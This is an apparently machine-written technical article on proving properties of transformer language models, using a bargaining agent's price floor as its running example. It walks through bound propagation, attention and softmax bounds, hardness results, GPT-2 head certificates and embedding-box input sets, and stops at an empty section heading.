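# The scale gap between verifiable neural networks and language-model agents

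## What it means to prove something about a negotiating language model

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved, one instruction at a time, that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. A neural network is also a program, made up mostly of multiplications and additions with learned numbers, and researchers have tried to prove things about networks since about 2010. They have to prove different kinds of properties, because nobody can define mathematically what a correct translation from English into Hindi is, for example, so there is no theorem to prove about a translation network as a whole. But some narrower requirements on what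 a network must do or must never do can be stated exactly.

A language model is a network that reads text and predicts what comes next. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act over many steps. Such agents already haggle over prices and buy goods. The models inside them are transformers, a type of network. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification method for transformers. The transformers studied in that line of work are far smaller than the ones that bargain, and the question is how much of that gap proofs have closed.

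### A price floor as a specification

Suppose an agent sells an item for an owner who has told it never to accept or offer a price below 100 dollars, whatever the buyer writes. Economists call the 100 dollars a reservation price, the lowest price a seller will accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "individually rational" if it never takes a price worse than its own limit. The paper's definition of the bargaining game gives a breach a utility of minus infinity, so better deals elsewhere cannot make up for it.

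To prove anything about this agent, one first needs a specification: the set of allowed inputs together with the condition that the output must meet. For the seller it reads:

*For every conversation in a set D, the output never commits the seller to a price below 100 dollars.*

Both halves require a choice. The set D could contain every text that fits into the model's input, every conversation of at most ten rounds (the limit in the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues), or only the rewordings of one particular conversation. A guarantee that holds "whatever the buyer writes" requires the first, which is the largest. A smaller D makes the proof easier but the claim weaker.

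The other decision is what counts as a commitment. If the agent writes that it "could see 95 working for someone", it is unclear whether it has made an offer. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free dialogue may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and that nobody can compute outcomes reliably until this is settled. They settle it with tool calls, which are structured commands that the surrounding software reads and executes. One call makes an offer at a price, another accepts or rejects the buyer's offer, and a third only carries chat. These calls make the output condition exact. The agent breaks it by issuing an offer call with a price below 100, or by accepting while the buyer's standing offer is below 100.

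Verification researchers have handled properties like the price floor before, where an output must stay within a threshold over a whole region of inputs. Albarghouthi describes the best-known case, a 2017 study by Katz and colleagues of a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. One property requires the network's score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the aircraft flies fast. But that network's inputs are six quantities such as speeds and angles, and a domain expert could say which regions mattered. Albarghouthi holds that specifying the right property is harder than checking it.

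A sensible owner would enforce a price floor with a filter outside the network, which is easier than proving that the network obeys it. In the simulated market of *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the software around the model intercepts any purchase above the buyer's budget and makes the model sample another action. A seller's filter would only have to compare the price with 100 dollars. This would guarantee nothing about the network itself, which may still try to sell at 60 dollars every time. The filter can also check only what it can parse. The offer call in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator has a field for a side offer next to the price, so a seller could keep the price at 100 dollars, include a 30-dollar accessory, and go below the floor without failing the check. Proofs about the network itself would be useful for properties that nobody can write a filter for.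 The price floor is a fair first test of such proofs because it is about as simple as a property of an agent gets.

### Why samples and failed attacks do not settle it

Researchers usually test whether agents respect their limits by letting them bargain and counting the violations. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 agents through 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. It counted an episode as a critical violation if the agent went outside the price bounds, broke its own reservation price or took an invalid action. Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no critical violations. The worst, Qwen3.6-Plus, had them in 37 of its 1,800 episodes (2.06%).

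Zero breaches in 1,800 episodes is good evidence about similar conversations. If the episodes were independent draws, the true breach rate would lie below about 0.17% with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to about one breach in every 600 sales. (The rule of thumb for a count of zero is three divided by the number of trials.) This bound applies only to the simulator's buyers, whose prices come from a fixed formula while another language model puts them into words. Some of these buyers bargain hard and use pressuring language, but none searches for a message that would make this particular seller fail, as a real buyer with time and a financial motive might.

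The rates also depend on the mix of conversations. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. When there was a price both sides could accept, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of cases. When there was no such price, sellers broke theirs at rates from zero for OpenAI's o3 to 2.30% for GPT-4.1, although the instructions listed the hard limits and required a check before every decision. A violation rate therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of conversations, but the specification doesn't include a distribution.

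A counterexample to the specification is an allowed input on which the network breaks the property. Here it would be a conversation in D that ends with the agent selling for 99 dollars. Researchers look for counterexamples with automated attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards worse and worse inputs. A successful attack refutes the specification. However, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) stresses that a failed attack gives no mathematical guarantee that the region is safe, since the bad input may be somewhere the search did not look.

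A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property or to find a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always does one or the other. Most large-scale methods are sound but incomplete, so they can stop without an answer. When a verifier proves the property, it produces a certificate, a computed bound showing that the property holds for all allowed inputs, for instance that no conversation in D can bring the price below 103 dollars.

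An unsound verifier gives little more assurance than a test, but users can tolerate an incomplete one. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete even for networks built from one very simple nonlinear function, so every known method can take exponential time on bad cases. Soundness also has a limit, because the proof usually treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, while computers round. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks proved robust in exact arithmetic turned out not to be robust at the level of bits.

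Most proofs in the literature concern local robustness, the property that the output decision stays the same for all small changes to one given input. For example, a network that labels a film review as positive must still do so if someone replaces "delightful" with "enjoyable". Shi and colleagues state a general problem that covers local robustness and many other properties. They minimise a weighted sum of the network's outputs over a set S of inputs and check that the minimum is positive. For local robustness, S is a small ball around one example. For the seller, S has to be all of D, because a certificate for one conversation and its near neighbours covers no other conversation. Local robustness also requires only that the decision stay the same, whether or not it is correct. An agent that accepts 60 dollars in some conversation, and still accepts it under every slight rewording, is robust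 there.

### Bounds on a toy network

How can a computer check infinitely many inputs? The main technique is bound propagation, which carries lower and upper bounds through a network layer by layer, from the inputs to the output. A network with a single nonlinear step is enough to show it. The step is the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let x be a score between −1 and 1 for how hard the buyer pushes, and let the seller's offer be

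offer = 110 + 5·ReLU(x) − 5x.

If x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x, the last two terms cancel, and the offer is 110 dollars. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the offer is 110 − 5x, which rises to 115 for the gentlest buyer. So the true minimum is 110 dollars. Suppose the owner wants a proof that the offer never falls below 108.

The crudest method gives every quantity an interval. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so 5·ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 5, and −5x between −5 and 5. Adding the lowest values gives 110 + 0 − 5 = 105. This bound is sound, because the offer is never below 105, and it proves a floor of 100. It cannot prove a floor of 108, because the sum combines two worst cases that never occur together. The term −5x reaches −5 only at x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1, not 0. Albarghouthi describes intervals as non-relational for this reason, and gives the extreme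 case of a network that computes x − x. On inputs from 0 to 1, the intervals allow any output from −1 to 1, though the answer is always zero.

The cure is to keep x in the formula for as long as possible. ReLU(x) is never less than x, whatever x is. Replacing ReLU(x) by x therefore can only lower the offer, and the result is

offer ≥ 110 + 5x − 5x = 110.

The terms in x cancel before anyone inserts a number, and the bound is exactly the true minimum. The floor of 108 is proved.

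Replacing ReLU(x) by x is an example of a relaxation, a simpler function or set that encloses a nonlinear operation so that bounds can be computed. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that the line αx lies below ReLU(x) for any slope α from 0 to 1. With a general α, the toy bound becomes 110 − 5(1 − α)x, and its lowest value is 110 − 5(1 − α). A slope of 0 gives the interval bound of 105 again, and a slope of 1 gives 110. Every slope in this range is sound, but some are much more useful than others, so modern verifiers tune the slopes by gradient methods, much as one trains a network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which linear bounds are exact at the layers that only multiply by constants and add, and sound but inexact at the nonlinear ones. In a deep network, the slack from each nonlinear step passes into the next,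 whereas the toy network has only one such step and a lucky cancellation.

A zonotope also preserves relations between quantities. It is a symmetric convex set, written as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms that each range from −1 to 1. Quantities that share an error term vary together. In the toy network, x is itself an error term, ε₁. For a ReLU on inputs from −1 to 1, Albarghouthi derives the zonotope 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ represents the slack in the approximation. Inserting this into the formula gives an offer of 111.25 − 2.5ε₁ + 1.25ε₂. Its lowest value, at ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = −1, is 107.5 dollars, which is a tighter bound than intervals give but still below 108. The lower edge of this zonotope is the line 0.5x, so it amounts to a linear bound with α fixed at one half.

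When a bound falls short like this, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. As Li and colleagues describe it, a case is finished if its lower bound clears the floor. Otherwise, the verifier takes the input where the bound is lowest and runs the real network on it. With α at one half, that input is x = 1, where the bound is 107.5 but the real offer is 110. The counterexample is spurious, a product of the relaxation, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. For x at or above zero, ReLU(x) is x and the offer is 110. For x below zero, ReLU(x) is zero and the offer exceeds 110. Both cases clear 108, which completes the proof.

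One ReLU needed one split, but k ReLUs whose inputs can take either sign may produce as many as 2ᵏ cases, and much of the research is about choosing the order in which to split them. Li and colleagues first split the neuron whose relaxation adds the most error at the spurious counterexample, the point that blocks the proof. In their example, one neuron's inputs span 20 units and another's span only 8, but the narrower one is the better one to split because it contributes an error of 2.0 at that point, compared with 1.0 for the wider one.

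This leaves a choice between limiting computation and being certain of an answer. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a verifier that makes a fixed number of passes through the network stays sound however loose its bounds are. Its computation grows only with the size of the network, but it may fail to prove things that are true. Splitting restores completeness, but the computation required can grow exponentially.

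### From the buyer's message to the next token

The seller's real network is a transformer. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives its full computation, which is short enough to follow from start to finish.

A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it, and in the classic design adds a second list that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers with identical structure then revises these lists repeatedly, keeping one list per token.

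Each layer begins with layer normalization. For each token, the network subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Tokens then exchange information through attention. The network computes three new lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query entry by entry with the key of each token up to and including itself, and sums the products to get a score for each pair. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted average of the values. An attention head is one copy of this computation, and a layer runs several in parallel, combines their outputs and adds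 the result to the token's numbers. After another normalization, a small conventional network with a smooth variant of ReLU processes each token separately, and its output is added as well. Attention is the only step that mixes tokens, as *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) observes, so the buyer's words can influence the seller's price only through attention.

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again, so a sentence of twenty tokens takes twenty passes.

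The softmax has an awkward consequence for the word "never". Its probabilities are always strictly between zero and one. If the software draws the next token at random from them, every sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing, including one that accepts 60 dollars, and the specification is false before anyone has computed a bound. It has a chance of being true if the software discards unlikely tokens, or if it always takes the most probable one, the rule known as greedy sampling. (Zhang and colleagues ran their agents at a temperature of zero, which amounts to the greedy rule.) Under that rule the property turns into a comparison of scores. Suppose the buyer's standing offer is 60 dollars and the next token must be either "accept" or "reject". The verifier has to show that

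score("reject") − score("accept") > 0

for every conversation in D that reaches this point. This is the same kind of problem as the toy network, a number that must stay above a floor.

However, it covers only one token. A price can take several, and Bergemann and colleagues' agents write out private reasoning before each tool call. The model may therefore run many passes between the buyer's message and the commitment, each using the output of the last. To account for this, D could contain every text that the agent can write, as well as everything the buyer can. If no single step from any text in D completes a sale below 100 dollars, then no chain of steps does either. But D is then much larger and includes bizarre texts that the agent would never write, and the property may well fail on some of those.

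Text, attention and size each make a negotiating language model harder to verify than the toy network. The toy input ranged over an interval, which is easy to bound, but a conversation is a string of discrete tokens with nothing halfway between "accept" and "reject", and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. The toy network multiplied x only by fixed numbers, whereas attention multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the input, and straight lines fit such operations less well. The toy network also has only one ReLU, while the two open models that Bergemann and colleagues trained to bargain have 8 billion and 14 billion learned numbers. A verifier has to pass its bounds through every layer of these models, and the bounds get looser along the way.

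## Why attention is hard to bound

An attention head multiplies a query by a key, both of which change with the text. It then applies softmax to the scores, so each token's weight depends on every token's score. Researchers have studied verification extensively for simpler networks without these steps, but *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the work on transformers as still "at a very early stage".

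### Planes around a product

Take one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key, and suppose the earlier layers have given the bounds 1 ≤ q ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ k ≤ 1. Bound propagation needs planes of the form αq + βk + γ that stay below, or above, the product qk over this whole rectangle. One can find them by noting that q is never below its lower end and k is never below its lower end, so the product of the two distances cannot be negative:

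(q − 1)(k + 1) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out gives qk ≥ −q + k + 1, which is a plane below the product. There are four ways to pair the ends of the two intervals, and each gives a plane:

- (q − 1)(k + 1) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ −q + k + 1
- (3 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ q + 3k − 3
- (q − 1)(1 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ q + k − 1
- (3 − q)(k + 1) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ −q + 3k + 3

For q between a and b and k between c and d, the McCormick planes bound the product qk from below by cq + ak − ac and dq + bk − bd, and from above by dq + ak − ad and cq + bk − bc. Shi and colleagues use one lower and one upper plane in their verifier. They prove that no other bounding plane has a smaller total gap to the product over the rectangle. The two lower planes tie on this measure, as do the two upper ones, so they use the first of each pair.

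At the midpoint of the rectangle, where q = 2 and k = 0, the true product is 0, but both lower planes give −1 and both upper planes give 1. In general, the error at the midpoint is a quarter of the product of the two widths, here 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. Halving both widths reduces the error to a quarter.

A real score is a sum of many such products. For each score, a head in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, multiplies 64 pairs of numbers, adds the results and divides by 8. If all 64 pairs had the widths in this example, the planes would be off by 64/8 = 8 in each direction at the midpoint. This is a large error, because a difference of 8 between two scores makes one token's weight about 3,000 times the other's.

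### From scores to attention weights

Now let the score of one token be the single product qk, which ranges from −3 to 3 over the rectangle, and let a second token have a fixed score of 0. As Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, note, softmax with two tokens reduces to the logistic function. A score of s gives the first token the weight

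1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The attention weight is 0.047 for s = −3 and 0.953 for s = 3. The verifier can therefore bound the weight only between about 0.05 and 0.95, which is only slightly narrower than the range from 0 to 1 that contains every attention weight.

If q and k vary independently, all of these weights can occur and the bound is exact. But usually both come from the same text. Let x again be a score between −1 and 1 for how hard the buyer pushes, and let q = 2 + x and k = x. The attention score is then 2x + x², which never falls below −1, so the weight never falls below 0.27. Suppose the seller's offer is the weighted average of 130 dollars, the value stored at the first token, and 95 dollars, the value at the second. The lowest offer it can make is 104.41 dollars. Treating q and k as independent gives a lower bound of only 96.66 dollars, which is too low to prove the floor of 100.

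The planes do better. Substituting q = 2 + x and k = x into the first lower plane gives −(2 + x) + x + 1 = −1, which is the true minimum of the score and is enough to prove the floor. The x terms happen to cancel, as they did in the ReLU example. The plane still doesn't match the score elsewhere, since it gives −1 for every x, including x = 0, where the true score is 0.

In a real head the values vary too, so the weighted average is a second product of two changing quantities, with its own bounding planes and error. Softmax adds more error. Shi and colleagues break it into exponentials, a sum and a division, and enclose the exponentials and the reciprocal between straight lines. Their bounds do not use the fact that the weights add up to one. Wei and colleagues replace the lines with curves that convex optimisation methods can still handle, and prove that the curves are never looser.

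### Slack from one layer to the next

If a layer's input ranges for the query and the key are both twice as wide as necessary, the error of the planes that bound their product is four times as large, and the next layer starts from even wider ranges.

Shi and colleagues measured this effect in small classifiers of restaurant and business reviews with one, two and three layers. For one word at a time, they computed how far its embedding could move with the label still provably unchanged. With plain intervals, the average certified distance fell from 0.00031 with one layer to 0.00000022 with two and 0.0000000007 with three. Their linear bounds certified much larger distances, but these also shrank, from 0.48 to 0.15 to 0.07. The distance to the nearest word that actually flipped the label stayed at about 1.0 to 1.1, so there is no sign that the deeper networks were more fragile. The linear bounds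 covered 48% of that distance with one layer and 7% with three.

Layer normalization makes this worse because it divides by a standard deviation. To bound a quotient from above, the verifier needs a lower bound on the denominator that is well above zero. The standard deviation is computed from squares, and if a number can range from −1 to 1, the best usable linear lower bound on its square is zero. When many of a token's numbers can cross zero, the lower bound on the standard deviation is therefore close to zero, and the bound on the quotient becomes very large.

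Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training their main models without the division in the normalization, which left accuracy almost unchanged (91.5% instead of 91.7% for the one-layer model). The average certified distance for that model was 0.48 without the division and 0.019 with the standard normalization. The two versions scale their embeddings differently, so it is fairer to compare each certified distance with the distance to the nearest word that flips the label. The certificate covered 48% of that distance without the division and 0.13% with the standard normalization. This only helps someone who is willing to train a new model, because the owner of a finished bargaining agent has to verify it with the normalization it already has.

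### Softmax or the product

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) write in *Vertex-Softmax* that transformers remain hard to verify and that "softmax attention is the reason". But their main theorem gives a fast, exact solution for the softmax step on its own when each score lies in a known interval and the values are fixed.

Suppose three tokens carry values of 95, 110 and 130 dollars, and each score can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The average is lowest when every score is at one end of its interval, which leaves eight combinations. The theorem narrows these further by showing that the minimum comes from raising the scores of the tokens with the lowest values and lowering the rest, so we only need to check how many to raise. Raising only the first gives an average of 100.33 dollars, raising the first two gives 104.24, and raising none or all gives 111.67. The minimum is therefore 100.33 dollars,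 which proves the floor. With K tokens, there are K + 1 candidates to check instead of 2ᴷ.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method using only the score intervals and the values can give a better bound than this. Any remaining slack must come from relationships the intervals leave out, such as two scores rising together or a token's value falling when its score rises. On synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens, their exact solution narrowed the gap between the certified bound and the best attack by only 13% to 20%, compared with the curves of Wei and colleagues. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the attack missed the worst case, but most of the slack probably came from outside the softmax step.

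Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the difficulty comes from the product of query and key, and proves that this product makes the problem hard even when everything else is trivial. The proof uses a head with two tokens. Each free entry of the token vectors ranges independently over its own interval, so the allowed vectors fill boxes. The tokens' values are fixed at 1 and 0, so the output is the weight on the first token. The second token's score is always 0, so that weight rises whenever the first token's score rises, and softmax adds no further difficulty.

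Finding the highest output therefore means finding the highest score. Ataei chooses the head's learned numbers so that this score encodes a graph, a set of points with edges between some of them. The highest score then gives the largest number of edges that one can cut by dividing the points into two groups. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method that always solved it would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

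Guaranteeing even a rough answer is also hard. If the score can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no fast algorithm can get within a two-hundredth of the output's range on every such head, unless P = NP, which would mean all those other problems have fast solutions too. Ataei adds that if the Unique Games Conjecture (a statement about which problems resist approximation) is true, no fast algorithm can estimate even the largest score of two tokens to within a factor smaller than about 1.7.

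Softmax doesn't make verification harder in terms of computational complexity, but existing verifiers did lose a lot of precision at that step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified many more inputs to small image classifiers once they handled softmax exactly. Even in Ataei's own certificate, described below, the softmax approximation accounts for one of the three terms in the error bound.

### Two cases with exact answers

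The problem becomes easy if the query is fixed. The head's output is a weighted average, so it falls below 100 dollars exactly when the sum of

eˢ × (value − 100)

over all tokens is negative, where s is each token's score. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only. The verifier can minimise every term separately and add up the results.

Suppose the owner's instruction has score 0 and value 120, so it contributes 20. The buyer's word can be any of three synonyms, with scores 1, 2 and 0 and values 100, 105 and 90, which contribute 0, 36.9 and −10. The lowest total is 20 − 10 = 10, which is positive, so no choice of word brings the offer below 100. Raising the price being tested from 100 until the lowest total reaches zero gives the exact minimum, which is 105 dollars here. With 20 words and three synonyms for each, there are about 3.5 billion possible inputs but only 60 terms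 to compute.

Ataei proves that this method gives the exact worst case for boxes, ellipsoids and lists of substitutions. When the query's own token also comes from a list, the verifier repeats the calculation for each candidate, which is still fast. The hardness therefore comes from letting a query and a key vary together over a continuous set such as a box, not from the discreteness of text.

For a negotiating agent, this helps mainly in the first layer, the only layer whose input vectors come directly from a list of tokens. After one round of attention, the vector at each position depends on all the earlier tokens, so the number of possible vectors is again exponential. The last token before the seller's answer may be a fixed marker, which would fix its query in the first layer, but from the second layer on that query depends on what the buyer wrote.

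### A certificate whose error shrinks quadratically

The hard case is a varying query, which requires bounds that are fast to compute and not too loose. Ataei objects that earlier transformer verifiers gave no guarantee about how loose their bounds were, so nobody could tell whether a weak certificate was due to loose bounds or a fragile model. Ataei therefore studies how the error behaves as the allowed change to the token vectors gets smaller.

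If the vectors can move by a distance ρ, the head's output moves by an amount proportional to ρ. A first-order certificate has an error that is also proportional to ρ, so it overstates the movement by the same percentage however small ρ becomes. A second-order certificate has an error proportional to ρ², so that percentage shrinks with ρ and the bound is nearly exact when ρ is small.

The simpler of Ataei's two certificates is first-order. It computes an interval for each attention weight, then shifts as much weight as the intervals allow to the tokens with the most extreme values. This takes 1.4 seconds for a million tokens once the score intervals are known. Its weakness is that it treats attention weights and values as independent. If a change to a token raises its score but lowers its value, the bound still combines the highest weight with the highest value, even though no input produces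 both.

The second-order certificate keeps track of these connections with a technique called lifting. It puts all the perturbations and attention weights into one list and introduces a new variable for the product of every pair of entries. Each score, and the output, then becomes a weighted sum of these variables. A table of actual products is always positive semidefinite, so the certificate requires the table of new variables to be positive semidefinite too. This rules out many combinations of values that no input could produce. A table of actual products also has rank one, but the method drops this requirement because convex optimisation cannot handle it.

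The same scheme handles softmax. The solver can represent the lower side of the exponential curve exactly, and for the upper side it uses a chord, the straight line between the curve's two ends. If the logarithm of an attention weight can vary over an interval of width w, the chord is off by at most w²/8 times the largest weight. Halving the width from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts this bound from 0.5% to 0.125% of the largest weight, so this error also shrinks quadratically. Ataei proves the same for the error of the whole certificate and constructs an example where it shrinks no faster.

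A solver that stops slightly early on this optimisation problem can report a number below the true worst case. In a preliminary run, this happened on 230 of 60,154 problems. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound that stays valid even if the solver's answer is inexact.

### Relaxing one operation at a time

Most transformer verifiers enclose each nonlinear operation separately and then combine the results. The earlier example with q = 2 + x and k = x shows how this loses precision. The score there is 2x + x². Suppose a later step subtracts 2x, leaving x², which is never negative. A verifier that replaces qk with a plane cannot prove this, however it tunes the plane's slopes. The product is 1 at the corner q = 1, k = 1 and −3 at the opposite corner, q = 3, k = −1. A plane below the product at both corners is at most −1, the average of these two values, at the point halfway between them,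 where x = 0 and the true answer is 0.

Ataei generalises this argument to many operations. The operations' errors all occur at the same central input, so they add up. The verifier sums each operation's worst case, but in reality a single input has to produce all the effects at once.

The variance inside layer normalization is an extreme case. Suppose a vector of 768 numbers, the size in GPT-2 small, can move by a total distance ρ. One number can move by the full distance, or several can each move by part of it, but they cannot all move by the full distance at once. Bounding each square separately assumes that they can, which overstates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767.

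To test the theory, Ataei computed what is left of a GPT-2 layer's effect on a later head after subtracting its best linear approximation. Any proof that passes through several layers has to bound such remainders. Over 132 cases, the theory predicted that methods that relax one operation at a time would overestimate the remainder by a median factor of 140. CROWN, a standard linear bound propagation method, did 1.3 to 2.3 times worse than predicted at the two smaller perturbation sizes.

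### The test on GPT-2's heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Ataei tested all 144 heads on five short texts of 19 to 22 tokens, and let the vectors that each head reads move in any direction by a small percentage of their length. The quantity to bound was how far the head's output moved along its usual direction. Ataei compared the bounds with the true worst case, given by the exact method, when the query was fixed, and with the worst input that a search could find when the query varied.

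For heads reading five tokens, the table gives each method's median overestimate of the worst case, as a percentage of the range over which the head's output can vary.

| Query | Size of change | Intervals | CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

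The certificate was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its error shrank at the predicted rate, but CROWN's shrank about as fast or slightly faster, so the certificate's advantage is a smaller error rather than a faster rate. A version of CROWN that tunes its slopes did only slightly better than CROWN itself, and on one of the texts, increasing the tuning from 20 to 500 rounds made almost no difference.

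The certificate takes much more computing time than CROWN. CROWN needed 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while the certificate took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and five tokens, and 382 seconds with 13 tokens. The certificate's table of products has about 193 rows per token, so a 1,000-token conversation would need about 193,000 rows. Ataei describes a sparser version whose size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

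The changes to the vectors were also tiny. The certificate works best only for changes of up to about 0.4% of a vector's length. At 1%, 94% of the cases fell into a range where every method gave loose bounds on artificial heads. Replacing one word with another usually moves its embedding much further.

More importantly, each certificate covers a single head, not a whole model that reads text. It applies to changes in the internal vectors the head reads and to an output that is a weighted sum. Adding up 144 such certificates would not give a statement about the seller's price, because the vectors that later heads read depend on earlier layers, and the small networks between attention layers are nonlinear too. Ataei lists certification through many layers as the first direction for further work.

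### What hardness implies for a trained model

The NP-hardness result means that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds the exact worst case for every possible head and every box. But the proof uses heads whose parameters are chosen to encode difficult graphs, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such heads. ReLU networks are also NP-hard to verify, and verifiers still prove properties of many of them.

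The theorem also depends on the shape of the input set. For two tokens in balls centred on zero, with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard it is to compute for balls when there are more tokens or the values vary. The GPT-2 experiment used balls, so the hardness result does not formally apply to the heads tested there.

A proof also doesn't always need the exact worst case. If the seller's true minimum is 130 dollars, a bound that is 25 dollars too low still proves the floor of 100 dollars, but it would fail to do so if the true minimum were 101 dollars. The margin between the true minimum and the floor depends on the model and the set of conversations, and the complexity theorem doesn't cover either.

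Trained attention heads are not necessarily easy to bound. The scores in GPT-2 are sensitive to small changes, and only two of the 6,480 cases with a varying query had a single token that provably dominated the attention, which would have allowed a near-exact bound with little computation. Splitting the problem into smaller cases helped. For heads reading five tokens of one text, with changes of 1%, 24 rounds of optimisation per head cut the median uncertainty from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

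## Token inputs and the number of possible conversations

A buyer types text, but bound propagation works on ranges of numbers, so someone has to turn "whatever the buyer writes" into a set of inputs that a verifier can process. The choice of set determines how useful the proof is.

The sets of possible messages differ enormously in size. If the buyer's message is fixed except for ten positions, each of which can hold any of six words, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible texts. At 1,000 model runs a second, testing the seller on all of them takes about 17 hours. If the buyer can instead choose 20 tokens freely from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts, and the same computer would need more than 10⁸³ years. Checking every text becomes impractical well before 20 tokens. One free token takes 50 seconds, two take 29 days, and three take about 4,000 years.

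### Boxes around embeddings

Verifiers usually avoid these numbers by working with embeddings instead of tokens. The verifier takes one real text, looks up its embeddings, and lets each value in them vary by up to a small amount ε. The allowed embeddings form a box, or a ball if the verifier limits the total distance instead. Bound propagation handles such sets directly, and its running time does not depend on how many texts they contain.

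Most points in a box are no token at all. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers, so a box around one token has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, about 10²³¹, while at most 50,257 points in it can be tokens. A proof for the box covers all the other points too, so it proves more than anyone needs and can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with text. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "deal" at (0, 0) and "price" at (1, 1), and let the seller's score for "reject" exceed its score for "accept" by

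1 + 2x − 2y.

This margin is 1 for both words, so the seller rejects either way. But the smallest box around the two words also contains the point (0, 1), where the margin is −1. A complete verifier would return that point as a counterexample, although no buyer can type it.

A box can also contain too few real sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this mismatch between regions of numbers and real sentences, which they call the "embedding gap". They used 3,400 questions in which a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and 989 medical queries. An embedding function turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small two-layer network classified the result. The proofs cover the network but not the embedding function. They then altered the sentences with misspellings, missing words and similar changes, and measured what share of the altered versions fell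 inside at least one box. The table gives these shares next to the share of boxes that a bound propagation verifier could prove.

| Box around each sentence | Identity questions: boxes proved | Altered versions inside | Medical queries: boxes proved | Altered versions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted to altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

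The smallest medical boxes contain only 10 of the 11,209 altered queries, so their results are less impressive than they look. Fitting each box to alterations of its own sentence works better, though the test favors these boxes somewhat because it includes the same kinds of alterations. A complete verifier proved more of the fitted boxes (11.69% and 61.57%), and training the network against the worst points in such boxes raised the best rates to 45.87% and 83.48%. The safeNLP benchmark in the yearly verification competition also consists of boxes of this kind.

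The convex hull, the smallest convex set around the given points, is a tighter shape than a box. In the example with "deal" and "price", it is the line between them, where the margin is always 1. But Casadio and colleagues rule it out because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Instead, they rotate the boxes to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most.

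A box that contains only real sentences may still include some with different meanings. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got back "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in one box, a proof that the network treats them alike proves that it gets one of them wrong. The seller has the same problem. "I can pay 95" and "I can pay 105" may have similar embeddings, but the seller should refuse the first and may accept the second.

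### Moving the words closer together

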